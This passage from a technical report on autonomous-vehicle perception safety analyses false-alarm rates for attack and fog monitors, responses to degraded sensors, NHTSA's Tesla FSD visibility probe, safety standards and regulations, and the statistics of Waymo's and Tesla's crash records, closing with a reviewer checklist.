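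| Shadows | False objects with too few points | Dense false objects, mirrors | Fences, bushes, glass |

An altered stop sign passes every check in the table. The car can detect the change only by comparing the sign with a map or with data saved from an earlier trip.

### Why almost every attack alarm is false

Suppose attacks affect one hour of driving in a million. A monitor catches 99% of them and raises a false alarm in one hour in a thousand. In a million hours there will be about one real alarm and 1,000 false ones, so only about 0.1% of alarms are real. In general, if a share r of hours contain an attack, D is the share of attacks the monitor catches and F is the share of attack-free hours with a false alarm, then

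P(attack | alarm) = D · r / (D · r + F · (1 − r))

Catching 100% of attacks instead of 99% would barely change the share of alarms that are real. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but the false-alarm rate F would have to fall to about one hour in a million for even half the alarms to be real. At ten frames a second, that is one false alarm in 36 billion frames.

Requiring two monitors to agree can reduce false alarms, but less so when one cause, such as spray from a lorry, sets off both. If each monitor raises a false alarm in one hour in a thousand, independently of the other, both do so in one hour per million. If 5% of their false alarms have a shared cause, that rises to about 51 hours per million. With about one real joint alarm per million hours, only about 2% of joint alarms would then be real.

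The same monitor's alarms are far more reliable when it looks for fog or glare. If these seriously degrade the sensors in one hour in a hundred, a million hours contain 9,900 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so 91% of the alarms are correct. A carmaker should therefore treat the two kinds of alarm differently, because an alarm for a camera blinded by low sun needs an immediate response, while one for possible LiDAR spoofing is almost certainly false.

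Cars can't safely ignore attack alarms, even if most are false. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have 30 false alarms a day and one attack about every 33 days. Operators could review 30 recordings a day and check whether several alarms came from the same place. This would help protect cars that pass later, but the first car attacked has to respond before anyone reviews its data.

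### Responses that are safe when the alarm is false

Let q be the chance that an alarm is real, b the harm that a response prevents when it is, and c the harm that the response causes when it isn't. Responding reduces the expected harm if

q · b > (1 − q) · c

With q at 0.1%, the response must do less than a thousandth as much harm in a false alarm as it prevents in a real attack. The specimen requirement assumed that one needless hard braking in 1,000 causes a crash. Hard braking would therefore prevent only about as much harm as it causes, even if every attack would otherwise end in an equally serious crash that braking always prevents. It would also exceed the specimen limit of one needless hard braking per 100,000 km, because one false alarm in 1,000 hours is one per 30,000 km at an average of 30 km/h.

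Slowing gently is much less disruptive. A car that decelerates at 2 m/s² from 60 to 40 km/h takes 2.8 seconds and travels 39 m, and its stopping distance on a wet road falls from 43 m to 21 m. If the alarm is false, the passengers lose a few seconds. Slowing works less well on a motorway, where going from 110 to 65 km/h at the same rate takes 152 m and a car much slower than the traffic is itself a hazard.

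Switching to other sensors when one seems faulty keeps the car moving, but turning off a healthy LiDAR because of a false alarm may make the car's perception much worse. An attacker could also jam the LiDAR to make the car depend on its cameras, then put a printed patch in front of them. A safer rule is to keep braking for objects that the suspect sensor detects, but stop using its data as evidence that the road is clear. The car should also slow down, since the remaining sensors may have a shorter range.

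Stopping is the safest response for the people in the car only if it stops in a safe place. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) reported that cars from the robotaxi company Cruise sometimes entered a "fail state" and paused for long periods, while San Francisco's transport authority kept hearing of blocked lanes. Waymo had trouble with fog and promised software updates to improve its cars' "fog and parking performance", according to The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Briefly Sidelines Test Vehicles Due to Fog*.

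If a car always stops when something blocks its sensors, strangers can easily stop it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 853* describes a night ride in San Francisco during which someone reportedly stopped a Waymo this way, leaving two passengers feeling trapped. Waymo's support staff reportedly told them to stay inside. A stopped car can still be unsafe for its passengers, though stopping may have been the only safe choice here because a person was standing against the car.

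Asking a remote employee to check the scene works when few cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day and sometimes asked staff for confirmation. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, Waymo said the requests piled up and the delays added to congestion. Fog could have the same effect. If 200 cars ask for help at once and each of 20 employees takes a minute per request, the last cars wait nine minutes before anyone starts helping them.

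A car can hand control to a driver only if it has one and its sensors still work well enough for it to drive until the driver takes over. UN Regulation 157 normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 110 km/h, the car travels about 306 m in ten seconds.

If an alert comes two seconds late, a car at this speed travels another 61 m before it responds. On a wet road, the car needs 132 m to stop. If an obstacle was exactly that far away when the alert should have come, the car would still be travelling at about 80 km/h when it reached the obstacle.

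If a car relies on its driver to take over when sensor data is bad, the driver may also be too inattentive or drowsy to do so. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes how people become less watchful when a car handles routine driving smoothly. It reports that a Tesla hit a parked police car in Fairfield, California, in October 2026, and that the driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators had not confirmed that the software was active. A year earlier, Topka (2025), who heads the defects office at the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, had written to Tesla with concerns about a feature that might encourage drowsy drivers to turn the system on.

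| Response | If the alarm is real | If the alarm is false | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow gently | More time to detect and stop | A few seconds lost | First response to any serious alarm |
| Rely on other sensors | Works if they cover the same area | Less accurate perception | One blocked or faulty sensor |
| Pull over and stop | Ends the danger ahead | A delayed trip, possible obstruction | Several sensors degraded |
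| Stop in the lane | May prevent a collision ahead | Risk of a collision from behind | No safe path to the roadside |
| Hand over to a driver | Works if the driver is alert and has time | An annoyed driver who may ignore the next alert | Driver assistance, with an early warning |

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which relies on its driver in this way. It followed four crashes in which cars using the system had entered areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One car killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) put the number of cars with the software at about 2.4 million. The car in the fatal crash was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or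 Sun Glare*.

Tesla introduced its degradation detection software in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the detection software. NHTSA gives these dates but does not say that the crash prompted the update.

On 18 March 2026 the agency closed this first stage and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. By then it had counted nine crashes that killed one person and injured another. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the paper closing the first stage, said that the software had not detected common conditions that impaired its cameras, or had alerted the driver only immediately before the crash.

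Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the software either failed to detect the problem or warned the driver too late. In each crash, the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The glare or dust that hid the vehicle apparently did not trigger a timely warning, which is a common-cause failure of the detector and its monitor.

Tesla's own analysis found that the update, if installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, which does not mean it would have prevented them. Even if it had prevented all three, it would have made no difference to the other six. Nine crashes are also too few to give a reliable percentage, since three in nine is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

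The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million cars. In the document opening it, NHTSA extended its concern about the original detection software to the updated version and listed six more incidents to examine. It did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also believes it may have missed some crashes, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search. The count of nine is therefore a minimum, and a crash rate cannot be calculated from it without the distance driven in such conditions.

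### Photon counting and "Radar Saves Us"

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla claimed that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. If the term means giving the network the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture, the method could preserve detail that processing would discard. But it cannot recover detail from a saturated pixel or remove the randomness that stray light adds.

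Suppose a pixel receives 1,000 photons from the road or 1,050 from an animal. The difference of 50 is 1.6 times the random variation in the count, about 32. If haze from low sun adds 9,000 photons to both counts, the random variation rises to about 100, twice the difference. Software can subtract the average haze but not its random variation, so it would have to combine more pixels or frames to detect the animal. Tesla's claim may be true for some glare, but justifying the word "eliminated" would require evidence from cars driving into the sun.

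NHTSA asked Tesla for that evidence on 2 July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Any maker could use several of its 24 requests to evaluate a degradation monitor. The agency asks how far away the cameras can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the software takes to recognise an obscurity once it comes into view, and how long after that the driver is alerted. Tesla must list the conditions that the software cannot recognise at all.

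NHTSA also asked for counts of correct and false detections, and for details of any changes Tesla made to reduce needless braking or slowing in poor visibility, including how those changes affected the number of real problems detected. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A quieter alert may make false alarms less annoying, but a driver looking away from the screen may miss a real warning.

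In one request, NHTSA asked Tesla for test records and internal messages related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had already given the agency. NHTSA said the document appeared relevant to changes in the detection software and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone.

The contents of Tesla's "Radar Saves Us" document are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that it almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar catches situations that cameras miss. Playtech.ro's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* notes that the title might be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case. Playtech.ro's view is sounder until someone outside Tesla and NHTSA can read the document. Even if it describes cases where radar helped, the older radar in those cars may also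 have caused false braking, which was part of Elon Musk's stated reason for removing it.

Tesla had until 12 August to respond. On 5 August it asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, including those about photon counting, the radar document, the individual crashes and false alarms. The agency agreed the next day and set a new deadline of 23 September, as NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records. Tesla's answers to these requests are not public either. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a recall or a decision to close the case.

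### A Waymo car with a branch on its sensor

In his August 2026 talk, Dolgov said that a single leaf on a sensor can bring a robot to a stop. He showed a Waymo car that had caught a tree branch that its wipers could not clear. The car used its other sensors to drive itself back to the depot, according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). The other sensors served as backups in this case, although Dolgov also said in the talk that the three types of sensor are "not backups to each other".

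The car had no driver to warn, so the maker had to plan the whole response in advance. The car had to detect the blockage, determine which areas its other sensors still covered, and choose a route it could drive safely with that coverage. Going to the depot was also better for other traffic than stopping in the street, and staff there could remove the branch.

Waymo chose to show this single success, so it can't be used to estimate how often its cars fail to notice a blocked sensor or have to stop. A branch is also easier to detect than glare, because it stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves and the neighbouring sensors still work. Low sun can affect every forward camera at once and leave a picture that looks almost normal. LiDAR and radar would still measure distances in that case, but they couldn't detect the colour of traffic lights, so the car would need to avoid them,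 use a camera with a different view, or stop.

A carmaker can test how its car responds to bad sensor data by covering each sensor in turn on a closed track, then repeating the runs with low sun shining into all the forward cameras. For each run, it should record the time until the alarm, the distance travelled before the car reached a safe speed, and where the car stopped. It should also do runs in which it triggers a false alarm while the sensors are clean and another vehicle is following close behind.

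## Judging the safety evidence

To show that a car is safe enough, its maker has to provide test results and explain why those tests, on those roads and in that weather, justify letting the car drive. A safety case sets out this explanation as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a broad claim, such as "this car can drive without a driver in Phoenix", into claims narrow enough to test.

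*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents a safety case built with AMLAS, a method from the University of York for machine-learning components. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and produce 34 pieces of evidence. The case was large even though SMIRK does one job in a simulator. The developers warn that simulation is an especially weak source of training images without pedestrians. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) says AMLAS deals mainly with development, so a maker has to add evidence from cars already on the road.

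### A claim about fog

The claim "The car detects a pedestrian in fog in time to stop" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the car's speed, the pedestrian's clothing or the density of the fog. A testable version would be "When visibility is at least 100 m, the car drives no faster than 40 km/h and first detects an adult in a dark coat at least 26 m away."

The 26 m comes from the stopping equation. At 40 km/h, the car travels 10 m during the 0.4 s it takes for five scans to agree and the 0.5 s it takes for the brakes to respond. It then needs 15 m to stop, braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road.

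Suppose the car's LiDAR reaches 71 m in clear air on a target that reflects 10% of the light. The fog equation used earlier gives a range of 29 m at 100 m visibility, so the claim seems to hold with 3 m to spare. Fog-chamber tests by Li and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because their LiDAR correctly measured a dark board only in fog about half as dense as the equation allows. If fog weakened this car's laser pulses twice as fast as the equation predicts, the range would be 21 m and the car would hit the pedestrian at about 22 km/h.

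The maker could fix this without a better sensor by limiting the car to 30 km/h. At that speed the car needs 16 m to stop, which is 5 m less than the shorter range.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Objection to raise |
|---|---|---|
| The car estimates visibility correctly and limits its speed | Foggy drives past roadside visibility meters | Fog is patchy, so the car may enter a dense bank too fast |
| The LiDAR records enough of the pedestrian at 26 m | Chamber tests of the production LiDAR with a wet, dark coat | A dry or pale target would give too long a range |
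| The software confirms her within five scans | Recordings in real fog that developers did not use for training | The detector may have learned the pattern of simulated fog |
| The car stops in the remaining distance | Track tests with a full load and worn tyres | Freezing fog can leave ice, on which the car cannot brake at 4 m/s² |
| Below 100 m visibility, the car slows further or stops somewhere safe | Track tests with a sudden fog bank | A car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind |
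| The car misses at most 1 pedestrian in 100,000 | All of the above, and simulation with measured fog | No practical number of test runs can show this directly |

Doubts about the sub-claims add up. If the maker is 95% sure of each of the six, and the doubts are independent, the maker can be only 74% sure that all six are true. A reviewer should therefore ask which sub-claim is weakest and what happens to the pedestrian if it is false.

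### Which standard covers which failure

Several standards apply to this one claim, because a car can fail to detect someone in fog for different reasons.

| Standard | Type of failure | Example in fog |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A part or its software malfunctions | The LiDAR's laser loses power |
| ISO 21448 | The system works as designed, but the design is not good enough | A healthy LiDAR cannot reach a dark coat |
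| ISO/PAS 8800 | A machine-learning component is inadequate | The training data contained few people in fog |
| ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 | Someone attacks the car | A person at the roadside jams the LiDAR |
| UL 4600 | The whole safety case has a gap | Each supplier assumed that another had tested fog |

The crash in Tempe shows why ISO 26262 is not enough. The system reported no sensor failure, and it discarded the woman's earlier positions, as it was designed to do. ISO 21448 covers such design weaknesses and foreseeable misuse, but it explicitly excludes attacks, as *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* points out.

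ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds to both standards. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), it covers AI models and the AI system that contains them, while ISO 26262 still covers the complete vehicle function and the parts without AI. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended sources for the AI system's requirements, including the range of inputs the system will receive and any weaknesses that appear in use.

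A certificate of compliance with ISO/PAS 8800 does not establish that a system is safe. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) notes that the standard requires makers to test artificially generated rare cases but does not prescribe how to verify or measure the result. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes the more serious criticism that the standard assumes the vehicle's acceptable crash risk has already been converted into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, this has not been done for cars that drive themselves but can ask a driver to take over. The earlier conversion from crashes per million km to misses per encounter is one way to do it.

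ISO/SAE 21434 addresses attacks by describing how to manage security risks from design to disposal. UN Regulation 155 makes similar risk management a condition of approval, and in the EU it has applied to all new cars since July 2024. Neither sets a pass mark for spoofing tests like those described earlier. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires an independently assessed safety case for the complete system but does not set an acceptable crash rate.

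### What regulators require

The main UN, EU, US and Chinese rules set requirements for performance, testing or management, and leave the choice of sensors to the maker. UN Regulation 157, for example, specifies how far ahead an automated lane-keeping system must detect objects, but the maker may use any sensor that can detect them at that distance. The UN has also been drafting a wider regulation for driverless cars, based on a safety case and an audit of the maker. UN rules bind only the countries that apply them, so a reviewer has to check which ones apply locally.

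EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of driverless vehicles. The maker has to document its safety concept, undergo an audit and tests, and report on safety once the vehicles are in use. Driver assistance comes under UN Regulation 171, which requires the driver to stay engaged. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Netherlands approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under this regulation in April 2026 and kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request. At the time, an EU-wide vote was expected in October.

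US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard specifies how well driverless cars must perceive their surroundings. NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates defects and can order recalls, while states such as California issue permits. The federal rule closest to a sensor mandate requires new cars to show a human driver a rear-view image.

China approves automated car models individually and requires new types of car to meet cybersecurity rules. A draft national standard for driver assistance, published in September 2025, proposed compulsory safety tests from 2027.

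Approval under these rules therefore does not show that a regulator has compared cameras with LiDAR and found either one sufficient.

### How many miles without a death

A long record without a crash gives an upper limit on the crash rate. If crashes occur at random at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is

P(0) = e^(−λn)

At a rate high enough to make this chance 5%, a clean record would already be surprising. Setting P(0) to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, which is very nearly 3. With 95% confidence, the rate is therefore no higher than about

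λ = 3 / n

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2013. To show that a driverless car does no worse than this, a company would need to drive it about 275 million miles (3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death. A car twice as safe as the average would still have a 78% chance of at least one death over that distance. One death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

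By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in this example. Its record includes at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in Arizona, fell, and was hit by another car whose driver fled. The national rate includes deaths regardless of who caused them, so this one counts too. It also covers country roads and freeways, while nearly all of Waymo's miles are on city streets. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a separate statistical result on deaths.

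The rule also assumes that the car stays the same. Waymo drove about 50 million of its miles between April and June 2026. If it had installed completely new software at the start of April, those miles alone could only have shown that the new software's rate was below 6 deaths per 100 million miles, even if nobody had died.

For the fog claim, showing a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 encounters without a miss. At one encounter per 1,000 km, that is 300 million km of driving in fog. Instead, the maker has to rely on measured detection ranges, safety margins and tests of each sub-claim.

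#### Attackers who have not yet tried

Crash-free miles reveal little about attacks, because the crash rate from attacks is a product of two numbers:

crashes from attacks per mile = attacks per mile × chance that an attack causes a crash

If nobody has attacked the cars, the left side is zero whether the last factor is 1% or 100%. Even if Waymo's 271 million miles included no attacks, the 3/n rule would show only that attacks happened less than about once per 90 million miles.

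That limit could become irrelevant in a day if someone leaves an object on a street that many robotaxis use and it fools their software. A published method or a cheaper laser could have the same effect in many cities. Publishing a method does not make random crashes more common, so the statistics for them do not apply to attacks. Evidence about attacks has to come from tests in which a skilled person tries to make the car fail.

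### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of human drivers' crashes in the parts of five US cities where it operates, excluding freeways. The figures run to the end of June 2026 and count crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
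| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%.

The benchmark for injury crashes includes an adjustment for the 32% that people never report to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. Waymo's method has passed peer review in a study of the company's first 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports from that study 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

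*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent check from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The researchers read the federal crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each incident. They excluded 78% of the 736 reports from all companies as too minor. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The study was still a preprint in July 2026, its data end in 2024, and judging whether someone would have called the police is subjective.

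The two analyses use very different benchmarks for San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets that its cars use, whereas the IIHS benchmark includes Oakland and the suburbs. The size of the improvement depends on the benchmark, but it is large in both analyses. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 90% below its own benchmark and, in the IIHS data, 76% below the IIHS benchmark.

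The IIHS sample contains only one pedestrian crash, which is too few to show a difference. Waymo's larger record has 7 pedestrian injury crashes, compared with about 93 expected. The specimen requirement would allow about 4 collisions from missed pedestrians over the same distance, but the published total does not show whether Waymo met that requirement, because it does not separate perception failures from other causes. In the Santa Monica crash, for example, Waymo says the car detected the child immediately.

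A car that brakes for false alarms should be hit from behind more often, so rear-end crashes give some evidence about needless braking. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often, and that 40% reduction could be due to chance. The data show no increase in cars being hit from behind, although the average could hide a few crashes caused by needless braking.

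Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say that comparing new robotaxis with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo's work with the reinsurer Swiss Re partly answers this criticism. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than those from 2018 to 2021. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains little of the difference, at least in insurance claims.

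Empty cars may also explain part of the lower injury rate, since nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study. They cannot explain the lower rate of airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags deploy even when the car is empty.

Infobae also reports that Waymo registered 797 crashes with the federal government in six months. That count is weak evidence about safety without the distance driven and the severity of the crashes. In Waymo's data, 41% of reported crashes with other vehicles or fixed objects changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. But a low average can hide a serious problem in one situation, such as a construction zone. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that company dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down such cases.

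### Tesla's crash figures

Tesla has claimed that Full Self-Driving is up to ten times safer than a human driver. A Reuters investigation, described in Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, found that the company had counted only crashes in which an airbag deployed for its own cars, but all crashes, including minor ones, for the United States. If airbags deploy in one crash in five, this method makes an average driver look five times safer than average. Tesla also compared its cars with a much older national fleet.

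The same investigation found a similar problem in Europe, where a Tesla manager told Swedish regulators that the software could save 32,000 lives. The figure used US data and assumed that every vehicle was a Tesla running the software. In June 2026, two US senators asked NHTSA whether it had checked Tesla's safety claims.

The federal reports on individual crashes are hard to use because Tesla has removed much of the detail. Popa describes two crashes in October 2025 in which a Tesla stopped in a freeway lane, was hit from behind, and its driver was killed. Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was on, but withheld the description of each crash and the software version, so the public cannot tell whether the software stopped the car for something that was not there. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three more deadly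 crashes, also with redacted records. NHTSA found nine crashes in its investigation of poor visibility but could not calculate a rate from them.

These cases show that people have died in crashes while the system was on, but not how often this happens per mile or whether the system was at fault. The IIHS researchers could use driverless mileage only from Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says other companies do not provide these figures, so it is impossible to know how often their cars crash.

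Tesla's driverless robotaxis have not driven far enough for a firm conclusion. Even if they had no crashes in the 380,000 miles they had driven by July 2026, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on their crash rate at about 7.9 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate of 4.06 in the IIHS study.

### Why crash rates cannot isolate the sensors

Waymo uses LiDAR and has better published evidence of safety than Tesla, which relies on cameras. Almost everything else about the two systems differs too, so we can't tell from this comparison whether LiDAR is the reason.

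| Difference | Waymo's robotaxis | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Effect on a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | No driver; remote staff can answer questions | The driver must watch and take over | A driver may prevent the software's crashes, or become inattentive |
| Roads | City streets, in the published comparison | Any road where the owner uses it, including freeways | Freeways have fewer crashes per mile |
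| Mapping | Detailed maps made in advance | Less reliance on such maps | A map can supply a lane or sign that the sensors miss |
| Software | Waymo's own detectors and planner | Tesla's own networks | The software may cause or prevent more crashes than the sensors do |
| Maintenance | Company staff and built-in cleaning systems | The owner | A dirty sensor performs worse |
| Reporting | Reports include minor crashes; mileage published by city | Mainly serious crashes; many details withheld | The two crash counts do not measure the same thing |

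According to Quartz (2026), analysts are concerned that Waymo's results come only from urban roads it has already mapped. Those results may not apply to a Waymo car on an unmapped road, even with the same sensors.

Comparing Waymo with human drivers doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors either. If half of human injury crashes involved drinking, speeding or phone use, a robotaxi that avoided all of those but none of the others would have 50% fewer injury crashes, even if it saw no better than a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues also warn that a lower crash rate than that of human drivers does not by itself make a driverless service safe.

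A fair road test of LiDAR would randomly assign two versions of the same car, one with LiDAR and one without, to the same streets, each with software trained for its own sensors. At Waymo's current rate of injury crashes, each version would have to drive roughly 500 million miles for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in that rate. A maker can learn much sooner from recorded drives, by testing two detectors with and without the LiDAR data as described earlier, and from closed-loop tests that count near misses as well as collisions.

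### A reviewer's checklist

1. **Scope:** Check that every claim names the roads, speeds, weather, light and software version. Send back any claim about fog that does not give a visibility.
2. **Target:** Follow the calculation from the acceptable crash rate to the permitted misses and false alarms. Ask who chose the crash rate and why.
3. **Worst conditions:** Ask for separate results for dark clothing, children, night, low sun and each kind of bad weather, with the number of encounters behind each result.
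4. **Test data:** Find out whether developers used the same recordings, streets or simulated damage for training.
5. **Lasting misses:** Ask for the longest run of frames in which the system missed each person, and whether the car could still have stopped.
6. **Shared causes:** For every claim that one sensor backs up another, ask which events would affect both and how the maker measured them.
7. **Attacks:** Require tests on the production sensors and software by people who know how they work. The tests should cover both hidden and false objects, and include matching runs without an attack.
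8. **Monitoring:** Ask how long the car takes to notice bad data and reach a safe speed, and how often the alarm is false.
9. **Crash rates:** Check that both sides of a comparison count the same kind of crash on similar roads. Reject a rate that comes without mileage or a confidence interval.
10. **Credit for a sensor:** If the maker says that a sensor made the car safer, or that the car does not need one, ask for results with and without it, using software trained for each case.
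11. **Changes:** Ask which tests the maker repeats after it updates the software, replaces a sensor or adds a new city.
12. **Access:** Confirm that an independent reviewer has seen the complete crash reports and failed tests, including anything withheld from the public.
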